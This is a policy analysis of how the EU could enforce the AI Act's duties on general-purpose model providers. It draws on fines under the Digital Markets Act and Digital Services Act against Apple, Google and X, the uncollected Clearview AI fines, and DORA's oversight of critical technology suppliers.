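The first court rulings on the Digital Markets Act were mixed. In June 2026 an EU court partly sided with Meta in one dispute, according to Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026). On 8 July the General Court dismissed Apple's challenge to the decision that brought its App Store and iPhone operating system under the law. Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026) notes that the judgment did not concern the €500 million fine and that Apple could still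 appeal on points of law. Apple had brought the case in January 2024, according to Telecompaper's *EU court dismisses Apple appeals against 'gatekeeper' status*. A first judgment on whether the law applied therefore took two and a half years, and a provider that disputes whether its model carries systemic risk could expect a similar wait.

Two weeks later the Commission fined Google €890 million: €460 million for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million for restricting how businesses could direct customers to other ways of buying (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The total is less than 0.3% of Christoph's estimate of Alphabet's turnover. According to PPC Land (2026), the investigations had taken more than two years, and Google had 60 days to comply or face daily penalties.

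Google had begun to make concessions before the Commission fined it. Axios' *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine* (2026) reports that the Commission called the company's proposed search changes "substantial progress towards compliance". The prospect of a fine can therefore lead a company to change its conduct, as can the fine itself. But rivals and app developers could check Google's and Apple's changes for themselves, which is rarely possible with an AI company's internal safety tests.

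### Working out whether a fine deters

A hypothetical provider has a turnover of €20 billion and a new model ready for release. Completing the tests that Article 55 requires would delay the release by three months, and each month on the market would bring in €60 million in profit. Skipping the tests would therefore earn the provider an extra €180 million.

The maximum fine is 3% of €20 billion, or €600 million. If the provider puts the chance of a maximum fine at 25%, the expected cost is

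0.25 × €600 million = €150 million

On these figures, the provider gains a net €30 million by releasing the model early. The Commission would have to raise the perceived chance of a maximum fine above 30% to remove that gain.

A daily penalty works differently because it applies to conduct that the provider can still stop. The highest rate is 5% of average daily turnover, which is about €54.8 million for this provider, so the penalty would be about €2.7 million a day. Selling the untested model earns the provider €2 million a day, so once a penalty at that rate began, it would do better to suspend sales and finish the tests. The penalty would not be enough if the model earned more than about €82 million a month, or €2.7 million a day.

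For any provider with a turnover above €500 million, a daily penalty at the maximum rate would take 219 days to reach the maximum fine. The Commission would rarely need that long to see whether the penalty was working.

### What the calculation leaves out

The most doubtful assumption is that the fine would be the maximum. If the Commission fined this provider the same share of turnover as Google, about 0.3%, the fine would be €60 million. Even if the provider were certain to be fined, it would still be €120 million better off. Google's case concerned a different law and a different kind of harm, and a reckless release might well bring a far larger fine. But a provider that bases its estimate on the Commission's recent decisions rather than the maximum will be much harder to deter than in the first calculation.

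Delay also makes a fine cheaper, because the profit from an early release comes immediately, while the fine may become final only after years of litigation. At an interest rate of 8%, an expected cost of €150 million in five years is equivalent to about €102 million today.

But a fine is seldom the only thing at stake. The Commission might also restrict the model, and a finding that a company neglected its safety duties could drive away customers or help people who later sue for damages. For a provider that sells mainly to banks or hospitals, those losses could easily exceed €600 million. Some companies also want to obey the law regardless of the penalty, as Ayres and Braithwaite pointed out.

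Some breaches are mistakes rather than calculated decisions. Microsoft, for example, left the browser choice screen out of a Windows update without noticing. The threat of a fine can prevent such mistakes only by persuading companies to spend more on checking their own work.

The calculation also uses a fixed chance of a fine, but that chance depends partly on what the fine would cost the EU. After the decision against Google, President Trump threatened the EU with a "substantial" tariff, according to a CNBC report cited by Webull. A tariff would fall on European exporters that have nothing to do with AI. If the Commission hesitates for that reason, large American providers will reasonably expect a lower chance of being fined than French or Chinese providers will, even though the American models may carry greater risks.

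Finally, the ceiling depends on a company's revenue, not on the damage its model could do. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that the less likely an offender is to be punished, the larger the penalty must be to deter an offence. Suppose that skipping the tests creates a 1% chance of an accident costing other people €20 billion. The expected harm is €200 million. For the expected fine to equal that harm, a provider with a 25% chance of being fined would have to face a fine of €800 million, a third more than Article 101 allows.

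## Dealing with firms that ignore a decision

A fine deters only providers that expect to have to pay it. The large American developers would struggle to avoid paying, because they have subsidiaries, bank accounts and customers in the EU. A company with none of these can ignore a decision with little consequence. Four EU countries have fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI since 2022, and as far as is publicly known, it has paid none of the fines.

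### How the Commission collects a fine

Article 299 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* makes Commission decisions directly enforceable when they order anyone other than a state to pay, so the Commission does not have to sue for the money. If a provider misses the payment deadline, usually three months, the Commission can take the decision to a member state where the provider has assets. An authority there checks only that the document is genuine and attaches an enforcement order. Bailiffs can then freeze accounts or seize property under that country's rules for ordinary civil debts.

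National courts can hear complaints about how the bailiffs behaved, but only the EU courts can cancel the fine or suspend its collection. An appeal does not automatically suspend collection, but in practice the Commission waits for the judgment if the company pays provisionally or provides a bank guarantee. A company that wins gets its money back with interest, so contesting a fine costs it little more than legal fees.

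Companies can ask the courts to suspend duties they are contesting. In 2023 Amazon won a temporary suspension of its duty under the Digital Services Act to publish an advertising archive. The Vice-President of the Court of Justice lifted the suspension in March 2024, partly because it would delay achieving the law's aims "potentially for several years". The courts would probably also refuse a provider's request to keep a dangerous model on sale during its appeal.

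If a provider has no office in the EU, the most useful assets for collecting a fine may be the money that customers there owe it. For example, if a French bank owes the provider €2 million for last month's use of a model, a French court could order the bank to pay that sum towards the fine instead. App stores, which collect subscriptions in Europe on developers' behalf, may also owe the provider money. But a provider that expects a fine can move its billing to a sister company that the decision doesn't name, so the Commission should name every company in the group that it can lawfully hold responsible.

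Article 299 has no force outside the EU. American courts have long refused to enforce other countries' penalties. In *The Antelope* (1825), the US Supreme Court wrote, "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." New York's statute on foreign money judgments expressly excludes fines. The EU has no agreement with China on collecting fines either.

### The representative in the EU

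Article 54 of the AI Act, reproduced in INNOQ's *Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. According to The Art of Service's summary, the representative keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years, supplies information on request and cooperates with the AI Office. The AI Office can write to the representative "in addition to or instead of the provider", as the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu puts it. A provider therefore can't plausibly claim that a letter never arrived, and at least some of its documents are available through the representative.

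The representative can do little else for the Office. It does not normally have the model's weights, so it cannot open the model for testing or switch it off. It also does not have to pay the provider's fine, because Article 101 allows the Commission to fine only providers. But the Digital Services Act allows authorities to hold a foreign platform's representative liable for the platform's breaches. If a similar rule applied to AI models, representatives would probably demand a large deposit before taking on a risky client, which would put some of the provider's money in the EU.

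A representative that has reason to think the provider it represents is breaking the Act must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why. This warns the Office but also leaves it without a contact in the EU just as a dispute begins. If the provider keeps selling without appointing a successor, the Commission can very easily prove a breach. It can also formally request compliance under Article 93(1)(a).

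### Clearview AI

Clearview, based in New York, copied more than 30 billion photos from the internet and sells police forces a tool that identifies people by their faces. Under the GDPR, one national authority normally leads a cross-border case. But Clearview has no office in the EU, so every national authority can fine it, though only on behalf of people in its own country, as heise's *Clearview* explains.

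| Country | Date of decision | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, and another €5.2 million in 2023 |
| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million, and up to €5.1 million more if the violations continued |

Without the conditional Dutch penalties, the total is €95.7 million.

The French authority also ordered Clearview to stop collecting photos of people in France and to delete those it had. It gave the company two months, after which each day of delay would cost €100,000. The additional €5.2 million covers 52 days of delay. The authority imposed it because Clearview had not shown that it had obeyed the order, although Fortune (2024) describes it as a penalty for not paying the first fine. France therefore had the kind of daily penalty that the AI Act lacks for models, but it made no visible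 difference, since such penalties work on companies that expect to pay them.

The Dutch data protection authority began investigating Clearview AI in March 2023 after complaints from people in the company's database, according to JURIST's *Netherlands data protection authority fines US AI company 30.5M euros* (2024). The decision cites, among other provisions, the GDPR's requirement to have an EU representative (GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Clearview AI Inc*). Clearview did not object to the decision in time and so lost its right to appeal.

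Clearview AI told the press that it has no place of business or customers in the EU and that the GDPR does not apply to it, according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024). This argument is legally weak, because the GDPR also covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. But the company's lack of a business presence there largely explains why the authorities cannot collect fines from it.

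Aleid Wolfsen, the Dutch authority's chairman, then said it was examining whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible. In his view, directors are already liable if they know of a violation, can stop it and choose not to, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. According to heise, experts disagree about whether data protection law allows this. Even if it does, the Dutch authority would face the same problem reaching a director's assets in New York as it does reaching the company's.

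Criminal law could put more pressure on individuals, because a manager facing charges has to weigh the risk of travelling to Europe. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Neither the complaint nor the Dutch inquiry is publicly known to have led to a penalty against any of them. The AI Act contains no criminal offences for model providers and no personal fines for their directors.

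Clearview has ignored some legal threats but responded to others. It appealed against a £7.5 million fine that Britain's data protection authority imposed in 2022, and a tribunal ruled in its favour in 2023. A higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025 and sent the case back. In the United States, Clearview agreed in June 2024 to settle a privacy lawsuit in Illinois, in a deal lawyers thought could be worth more than $50 million. It most likely settled that case, rather than ignoring it, because an Illinois judgment could have reached its assets.

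Clearview is an extreme example, however. It had no European sales to protect, whereas most providers of advanced AI models do.

### The case against X

The social network X publicly attacked its fine and challenged it in court, but it also paid or guaranteed the money and submitted plans to comply. The Commission opened the case on 18 December 2023 and issued its decision on 5 December 2025 (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*).

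Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, describes how the Commission showed that a blue checkmark no longer meant X had properly verified an account. Human reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application. The advertising archive made users wait three minutes and 20 seconds for every report, even an empty one, because the search tool checked for updates 100 times at two-second intervals. X had also rejected 95.8% of researchers' applications for data by May 2024.

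Fabbri points out that outsiders could have found most of this themselves. An Article 55 case about a company's internal safety tests would depend much more on evidence that only the company has.

X complained that the Commission had restricted its defence. Only its outside advisers could see the whole file, and they had to read it in a room with four laptops, two of which crashed. X said they had just five working days. The European Commission (2026) replied in its decision that the advisers never asked for more time, that technicians fixed the laptops almost at once, and that only five of about 3,800 documents had redactions. The AI Act's rules on access to the file are similar, so how the EU courts judge these complaints matters to providers of AI models.

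The Commission addressed the decision to X's Irish company, two American parent companies and Elon Musk personally. It treated them as a single economic unit, an idea from competition law that makes it harder for a group to escape a fine by moving assets between its companies. If the courts accept this approach under the Digital Services Act, the Commission will have a better argument for applying it to an AI provider, although the AI Act has its own definition of "provider".

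After the decision, Musk closed the Commission's advertising account on X. According to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, the Commission had stopped buying advertisements there two years earlier, so the closure did not affect its advertising. On 16 February 2026, Musk and the companies behind X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court. heise's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* lists three separate cases, one filed jointly by X's Irish company and its direct parent, one by X.AI Holdings and one by Musk.

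X had to pay the fine or provide a guarantee while the appeal is pending, and accounts differ on which it did. TechCentral.ie's *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation* (2026) reported on 19 March that a Commission spokesman had confirmed payment. Eleven days later, Alaphilippe wrote in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (2026) that the Commission refused to say whether it had received money or a guarantee. Either way, if the Commission wins the appeal, it should not have to pursue X for the €120 million.

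X also had to correct the breaches. In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's action plan on advertising and data for researchers, although the board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. The Commission gave X six months to carry out the plan, followed by an independent audit. Nobody will therefore know before 2027 whether the fine imposed in 2025, in a case opened in 2023, has led X to give researchers the access they were entitled to.

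### Grok

The Commission opened another case against X in January 2026, after people used the company's Grok chatbot to undress real people, including children, in photos. This produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

By then X had published three annual risk reports, none of which mentioned Grok. One described the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or closely enough connected to it that X should have assessed it. If companies can decide which services to include in their risk reports, they can leave out the most dangerous ones.

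The case was still unresolved on 3 December 2026. The AI Act's powers over models began only in August, so the Commission could not have used them in January. It can now examine how xAI, Grok's developer, manages the model's risks, if the model poses systemic risk. But the Digital Services Act remains the stronger law for this purpose, with higher fines and daily penalties.

### Pressure from Washington

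The US government treats many EU fines on American technology firms as trade disputes. In February 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum that proposed tariffs in response to foreign fines and digital taxes. In a report that July, the House Judiciary Committee (2025) called the Digital Services Act "a global censorship regime".

US pressure increased after the fine on X. Within two weeks, the US trade representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies, naming SAP, Spotify and Mistral AI among the possible targets. On 23 December 2025, the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans, including former commissioner Thierry Breton and Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate. None of the five was a serving Commission official. If the United States extended the bans to AI Office staff, they could no longer visit the US laboratories they supervise.

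In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X in the General Court. Brett Shumate, a department official, said the Commission was trying to reach American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). This argument makes little sense for X's Irish company but could help its American parents. Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson, said the Commission had "a lot of evidence" and was ready to defend its position in court. He did not expect the case to hurt wider relations with Washington, including the tariff talks.

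The clearest evidence of a delay comes from a competition case. In September 2025 Reuters reported that the Commission had held back a planned fine on Google's advertising business after its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine four days after the planned date. Trade policy evidently affected the timing, but such a short delay is not much of a retreat.

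The evidence that the Commission softened the X decision is more ambiguous. Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) called the fine lower than expected and noted that the Commission had not based it on the revenue of Musk's other businesses. The Commission could at least have tried to do so, because it had named Musk as an addressee. But it could also reasonably have thought that three transparency breaches did not justify a much larger fine.

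Alaphilippe, who runs the campaign group EU DisinfoLab, thinks the Commission handled the decision timidly. It announced its first fine under the law in a press release on a Friday afternoon, then refused to publish the decision, arguing that publication "could jeopardize the willingness of undertakings to cooperate". The House Judiciary Committee published the text in January 2026. The Commission published it only in May, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026). Alaphilippe's criticism is fair, because other companies need to read a decision to learn from it, and for months the Commission's opponents controlled how the public saw this one.

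The slow pace is harder to interpret. The questions about illegal content and disinformation in the original X case are almost three years old and are also the most likely to provoke accusations of censorship, so American pressure may explain the delay. But investigating a large platform takes time even without such pressure, and the Commission's case against Meta over scam advertisements took 32 months to reach preliminary findings.

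There is also good evidence that the Commission still acts against American firms. Daphne Keller of Stanford Law School wrote that the X fine answered "longstanding questions" about whether it would enforce the law in the current political climate, and that the fine was unsurprising because the breaches were so clear (Keller). The digital rights network EDRi also saw the fine as proof that the law could be enforced despite political pressure (*EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X*, 2025). The €890 million fine on Google and the findings against Meta came later, after more threats.

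American pressure has probably affected the timing and tone of some decisions more than their substance. Its effect on the size of the fines can't be measured from outside, because nobody knows how much the Commission would have fined X or Google without it.

### Keeping a product out of the EU

A company that doesn't want to follow EU rules can also refuse to sell in the EU. In 2024 Meta withheld new versions of its Llama models that could process images, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. The licences for those models and for Llama 4 denied rights to people and companies based in the EU. Apple kept its AI features off iPhones in the EU until April 2025, after raising concerns about the Digital Markets Act. These decisions are good evidence that companies will withhold products. Neither company was avoiding Article 55, which did not yet apply, so the decisions are weak evidence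 that the systemic-risk duties will make companies do the same.

The Commission cannot force a provider to release a model. If a provider keeps a model off the EU market entirely, it owes no duties under Chapter V for that model. But an American provider that blocks European visitors to its chatbot while selling the same model to a German software firm has still placed the model on the EU market.

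Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, if a model's original developer has clearly excluded the EU, another company that builds the model into a product and sells that product there counts as the model's provider. That company then has to meet the provider's duties for a model it did not train and may be unable to test properly, so most businesses would be wise to choose another model.

Leaving the EU market to avoid a fine is expensive. Suppose a provider with a turnover of €20 billion makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, at a profit margin of 30%. It would give up €1.2 billion in profit every year to avoid a maximum fine of €600 million. The Commission could still fine it for what it did before it left, since the Commission has at least five years to act. If a provider does leave, the Commission should act quickly, before the provider empties its European accounts.

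A model withheld from the EU market is a poor result for the EU if the main danger is misuse. A criminal outside the EU can still use the model to attack a hospital in Lyon, while the hospital's security staff can't use it to find their weaknesses first. European authorities faced a version of this problem in spring 2026, when they had no access to Claude Mythos but had to prepare for what similar models could do.

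### Which tools work on which provider

| | Contests the decision in court | Ignores the decision | Stays out of the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large US laboratory | Payment or guarantee during the appeal | Seizure of accounts and customers' unpaid bills | Collection of earlier fines |
| Chinese developer | The same | Seizure if the group has assets in the EU | Little, if its weights are downloadable |
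| Small publisher of open weights | The same, if it can afford a guarantee | Very little | Very little |

A large American laboratory has too much business in the EU to ignore a decision, so it will most likely go to court, as X did. The Commission's main problem would then be delay, because it would receive the fine or a guarantee within months but might wait years for a judgment on what Article 55 requires. The Commission should therefore write its decision carefully enough to survive in court, and keep checking in the meantime whether the laboratory has corrected its safety practices.

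Chinese developers differ greatly from one another. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, also owns AliExpress and has a European business to protect. The Commission could probably collect a fine from Alibaba, as long as it addressed the decision to a group company with European assets.

DeepSeek has much less to lose. It told the Italian data protection authority in 2025 that EU law did not apply to it, and anyone can download its weights. The Commission could fine it for failing to appoint a representative or answer an information request, without proving anything about its safety work, but would struggle to collect the fine. The Commission could still restrict DeepSeek's models under Article 93, but could not use that article to order internet providers to block access.

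Most small publishers of open weights should never reach this stage. If their model poses no systemic risk and has a genuinely free and open-source licence, they need neither a representative nor technical documentation, according to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*. They still have to follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. If a few students in Canada failed to publish the summary, a polite email would probably achieve more than a fine, which might cost more to collect than it raised.

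The difficult case would be a small publisher whose model posed a systemic risk. The publisher would lose its exemption from having a representative and would have to comply with Article 55. Few small groups can afford to train a model with 10^25 operations, but the Commission can also designate a less expensive model if it is capable enough. A group with no money and no office in Europe could ignore the designation, the request for a representative and the fine. Thousands of people might have copied the weights before the Commission had finished all three steps.

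## Putting pressure through customers and publicity

A regulator that cannot make a company obey may still have power over the company's customers. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has allowed financial supervisors to examine important technology suppliers to financial firms and recommend changes. They cannot fine a supplier for rejecting a recommendation, but they can publish the refusal and, as a last resort, make banks stop using the service.

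### Choosing the suppliers

Banks and insurers rent much of their technology, and its failures disrupt their business. Suppliers or other third parties were involved in almost a third of the major technology incidents in EU finance in 2025, according to *Report on major ICT-related incidents in the EU financial sector 2025* (2026), a summary by Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV.

The three European Supervisory Authorities (for banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets) decide which suppliers are critical. They published their first list, with 19 companies, on 18 November 2025. They started from the registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). The list includes large cloud companies, data centres, network operators and makers of specialised financial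 software (Morgan Lewis, *DORA*, 2025). Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft are on it, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not (Business Quarter, *European regulators consider direct AI supervision*, 2026).

The official text of DORA on EUR-Lex requires the authorities to consider how much damage a large failure would do, how important the supplier's financial customers are, whether those customers rely on it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. Reliance through a subcontractor also counts.

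A critical supplier from outside the EU has 12 months to set up a subsidiary in the EU. The rule formally binds the customers, because financial firms may not use a supplier that misses this deadline. A subsidiary is more useful to a regulator than the authorised representative that the AI Act requires, because it belongs to the supplier's group and may have assets.

### From a request to a recommendation

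The European Banking Authority is the lead overseer for each of the 19 critical suppliers, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026). A team from European and national authorities helps it, and the suppliers pay for the work through fees.

The overseer can request documents, question the supplier's representatives and inspect its premises. It normally gives notice of an inspection, but can skip this if notice would defeat the purpose. Outside the EU, it can inspect only if the supplier consents and the foreign authority does not object, so American suppliers can keep it out of their American sites. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, January 2026) reported that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited, even though the list included some EU subsidiaries.

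The overseer adopts recommendations within three months of finishing an inspection. They can cover security updates, encryption, contract terms or subcontracting. Before adopting them, the overseer gives the supplier 30 days to show how the changes would affect its customers outside finance.

After receiving the recommendations, the supplier has 60 calendar days to say it will follow them or explain why it will not. If it doesn't answer, or the overseer finds the explanation insufficient, the overseer must publish the supplier's name and the nature of the problem. The overseer can limit what it publishes if disclosure would endanger financial markets or do disproportionate damage.

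As worded, the publication rule does not cover a supplier that promises to follow a recommendation and then does nothing. The overseer should notice, because it can demand a report on the supplier's actions and, under a recital reproduced by Springlex (2025), is expected to monitor compliance. But a supplier that wants to avoid bad publicity still has some reason to agree and then delay.

### Where money comes in

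DORA has daily penalties, but only for failures to cooperate with the overseer's enquiries.

| What the supplier does | Daily penalty | Other consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information that the overseer demanded by decision | Yes | |
| Refuses an inspection in the EU ordered by decision | Yes | National authorities may require financial firms to end their contracts |
| Fails to report what it did about a recommendation | Yes | |
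| Ignores a "simple request" for information | No | The overseer can follow up with a binding decision |
| Rejects a recommendation | No | Publication if the explanation is insufficient, then possible action through customers |
| Accepts a recommendation but does not carry it out | No | Possible action through customers |

A supplier can therefore report truthfully that it has ignored a recommendation and pay nothing.

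The penalty can begin after at least 30 days of non-compliance. It can reach 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover and last up to six months, which comes to roughly

1% × ½ = 0.5% of annual turnover

For a supplier with turnover of €20 billion, that is about €550,000 a day and €100 million in total. The AI Act's maximum fine for withholding information about a model would be €600 million for the same company. However, DORA's overseer must impose a penalty once the conditions are met, while the Commission can choose whether to fine a model provider.

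### Acting through the banks

If a supplier rejects a recommendation, the authorities that supervise its customers take the next step. These authorities are mostly national, but the European Central Bank supervises the largest banks in the euro area. The authorities tell financial firms about the risks the overseer has identified, and the firms must take those risks into account.

If a bank does too little, its supervisor can warn it that a formal decision may follow within 60 days unless its contracts deal with the problem. The supervisor can then make the bank suspend its use of the service, partly or completely, until the supplier has fixed the problem or, where necessary, make it end the contract.

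This process is slow. About seven months pass between the end of the inspection and a suspension if the overseer takes three months to write its recommendations, the supplier takes 60 days to reply, and the bank takes another 60 days to respond to the warning. The bank then gets time to move to another supplier.

The financial effect could still be considerable. Suppose the supplier with a turnover of €20 billion earns €600 million a year from EU financial firms, at a profit margin of 30%. Losing all of them for six months would cost it €90 million in profit, slightly less than the maximum penalty. The loss could also outlast the penalty, which ends after six months, because customers who have gone to the trouble of moving may never return.

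Nobody knows yet whether the threat works. PwC Legal (2026) wrote in July that the authorities had taken no enforcement action against any of the 19 suppliers, and that the real test would come with the first recommendations. By July, the authorities had mostly been drafting oversight plans and setting up examination teams.

An early test may involve security updates. On 3 December 2026, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported that authorities were being urged to act on poor patching by large technology companies. DORA expressly lets the overseer make recommendations about patches, so this would be a fairly easy legal case. If a large cloud company refused to follow such a recommendation, the public would learn whether supervisors are prepared to make banks stop using it.

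### Evidence from the European Systemic Risk Board

The European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for dangers to the EU financial system as a whole, has relied on recommendations for much longer. It was created after the 2008 financial crisis and addresses its recommendations mainly to governments and financial authorities, which must act or explain why they have not. The Board cannot fine them, but it can make a recommendation public, and it can inform the EU's governments if it finds an explanation inadequate.

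The Board's follow-up reports mostly grade recipients as fully or largely compliant, with some exceptions on politically difficult questions. In 2019, for example, the Board recommended that the Netherlands lower its mortgage limit from 100% of a home's value, but the limit was still 100% several years later.

This record is weak evidence about AI companies. The recommendations go to public bodies, and the governors of national central banks sit on the Board that makes them and does the grading. A central bank gives up very little by following advice it helped to write, whereas a company that delays a model to run more tests may lose a great deal of money.

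### Bringing AI developers under DORA

At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said that specialist AI developers were likely to meet DORA's criteria in future, according to Business Quarter. They gave no timetable. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) says only that the law "could eventually reach" these developers.

Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining. DORA lets a supplier apply for designation itself and gives the authorities six months to decide. A plausible commercial motive is that a bank may find it easier to buy from a supplier that its own supervisors already examine.

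Financial supervisors can also reach AI developers indirectly, through the banks that use their models. In October, *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Reuters report that supervisors were asking banks about AI agents and Chinese-built models. A bank that has to justify its choice of model will probably ask the developer more questions, even if no supervisor has ever contacted the developer.

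If a bank uses an outside technology service for a critical function, DORA requires a contract that gives the bank and its supervisor the right to inspect and audit the supplier. The bank must also have an exit plan, with a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service. These rules apply whether or not the supplier is on the list of critical companies. They would probably cover a model used this way, so a developer may have to accept, in its contract with a bank, on-site inspections that the AI Office could not demand under the AI Act's rules on models.

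Many banks use models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the overseer can question these companies about their subcontractors. In serious cases, it can recommend that they not hire a particular non-EU subcontractor for critical work. If supplying a model through one of these companies counts as subcontracting, the model's developer could come under pressure without being on the list.

However, DORA protects the financial system, so an overseer would check whether a model is secure, reliable and replaceable. These checks would overlap with the cybersecurity duty in Article 55 of the AI Act, but the overseer would have little reason to check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

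### What the AI Act would allow

The officials in Paris were discussing DORA itself, not a version of it for general-purpose AI models. Any judgment about how well DORA's methods would work under the AI Act is therefore an inference from the two laws.

**Publishing refusals.** Unlike DORA, the AI Act does not require regulators to name a provider that rejects their advice. But it does not forbid the Commission from naming a model provider, as long as the Commission protects business secrets and other confidential information. The Commission came close to doing so in May 2026, when its spokesperson spoke publicly about its fruitless meetings with Anthropic over Claude Mythos.

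The Commission has to be careful about what it alleges publicly. In *Pergan* (2007), an EU court ruled that the Commission could not publish statements about a company's part in a cartel when its decision contained no formal finding against that company. The Commission could probably announce that a provider had missed a deadline or declined a meeting, but it probably could not say that the provider had broken Article 55 until it had adopted a decision finding a breach.

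Publicity would be most useful where the Commission cannot impose a fine, such as when a provider refuses a structured dialogue or breaks a binding commitment that went beyond Article 55. The Commission could already ask such a provider to explain itself within 60 days, but it would need new legislation to require an explanation, except where it could request the same facts under Article 91.

**Public procurement.** Governments, hospitals and universities buy AI products, and EU procurement law lets them set proportionate conditions linked to the contract. A ministry buying a chatbot could require evidence that the provider of the underlying model meets Article 55. It should accept other evidence besides a signature on the voluntary Code of Practice.

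Public buyers can also exclude a bidder for grave professional misconduct. In *Generali-Providencia* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a fine for breaking competition law could justify exclusion. A fine under Article 101 of the AI Act might well justify exclusion too. The bidder could become eligible again by showing that it had corrected the problem, which would give it a reason to improve even after the fine.

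None of this needs new law, but it depends on thousands of separate buyers. Most of them cannot judge a safety test, and many buy from software firms that use someone else's model. The Commission could help by telling buyers what evidence to ask for. Making such conditions compulsory across the EU would require legislation.

The AI Act doesn't require businesses that build on a model to check whether its provider meets Article 55, and the Commission has no general power to make them stop using a model. National authorities can act against finished products that are themselves dangerous, but only one product at a time. Under DORA, financial firms must take a regulator's findings into account and may have to suspend their use of a service. A similar rule outside finance would need new law.

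It would also need many more officials. DORA works through authorities that already supervise individual banks and insurers, but no authority supervises every shop, law firm and software company that uses a language model.

### Customers who cannot leave

DORA's final threat, ordering a bank to suspend its use of a supplier, is least credible against the critical suppliers it was designed for. A supplier is critical partly because its customers would struggle to replace it. Before ordering a suspension, a supervisor must consider whether it would disrupt the bank's business. Suspending a large cloud provider almost certainly would, and the provider knows this. In their autumn 2026 risk update, the three European Supervisory Authorities named external dependencies as a key vulnerability of the financial system, according to EBA's *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies, cyber threats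 and private credit* (2026).

Language models may be easier to replace than cloud services. A bank that uses a model to summarise documents can often connect its software to a competing model and test the results within weeks, while moving its data and programs to another cloud can take years. Pressure through customers could therefore work better on AI developers than on the cloud companies, at least until banks have built many of their processes around one developer's agents.

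There are few leading developers, so if supervisors made every bank drop one, most banks would probably move to the same two or three rivals. A failure at one of those rivals could then affect more banks at once. Suspending only the riskiest uses would reduce this danger and leave the banks less to replace.

### Harm to people who are not customers

Customers push a supplier hardest when they would suffer from its mistakes. A bank will complain about outages and leaks of its data, but it has much less reason to spend money over the risk that a model might help a stranger attack a hospital.

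The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, for example, harmed that company and its users, but businesses that used OpenAI's models for ordinary work had little practical reason to leave. Customers may still worry about their own reputations or whether the developer is also careless with their data, but these are weaker motives than a direct loss.

Dangerous abilities can attract customers. Banks and governments wanted access to Claude Mythos because its hacking skills could help them fix weaknesses in their own systems. A public warning that a model is unusually good at hacking might therefore bring its provider more requests for access than cancellations. The Commission would do better to publicise what the provider had refused to do, such as letting outsiders test its safeguards.

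Publicity alone has a poor record of changing what determined companies do. Public criticism from the Commission did not keep Twitter in the disinformation code, even though advertisers had a commercial reason to care what appeared beside their ads. A developer that gives away its model's weights has even less to fear from publicity, because people who download a free model have no contract to cancel.
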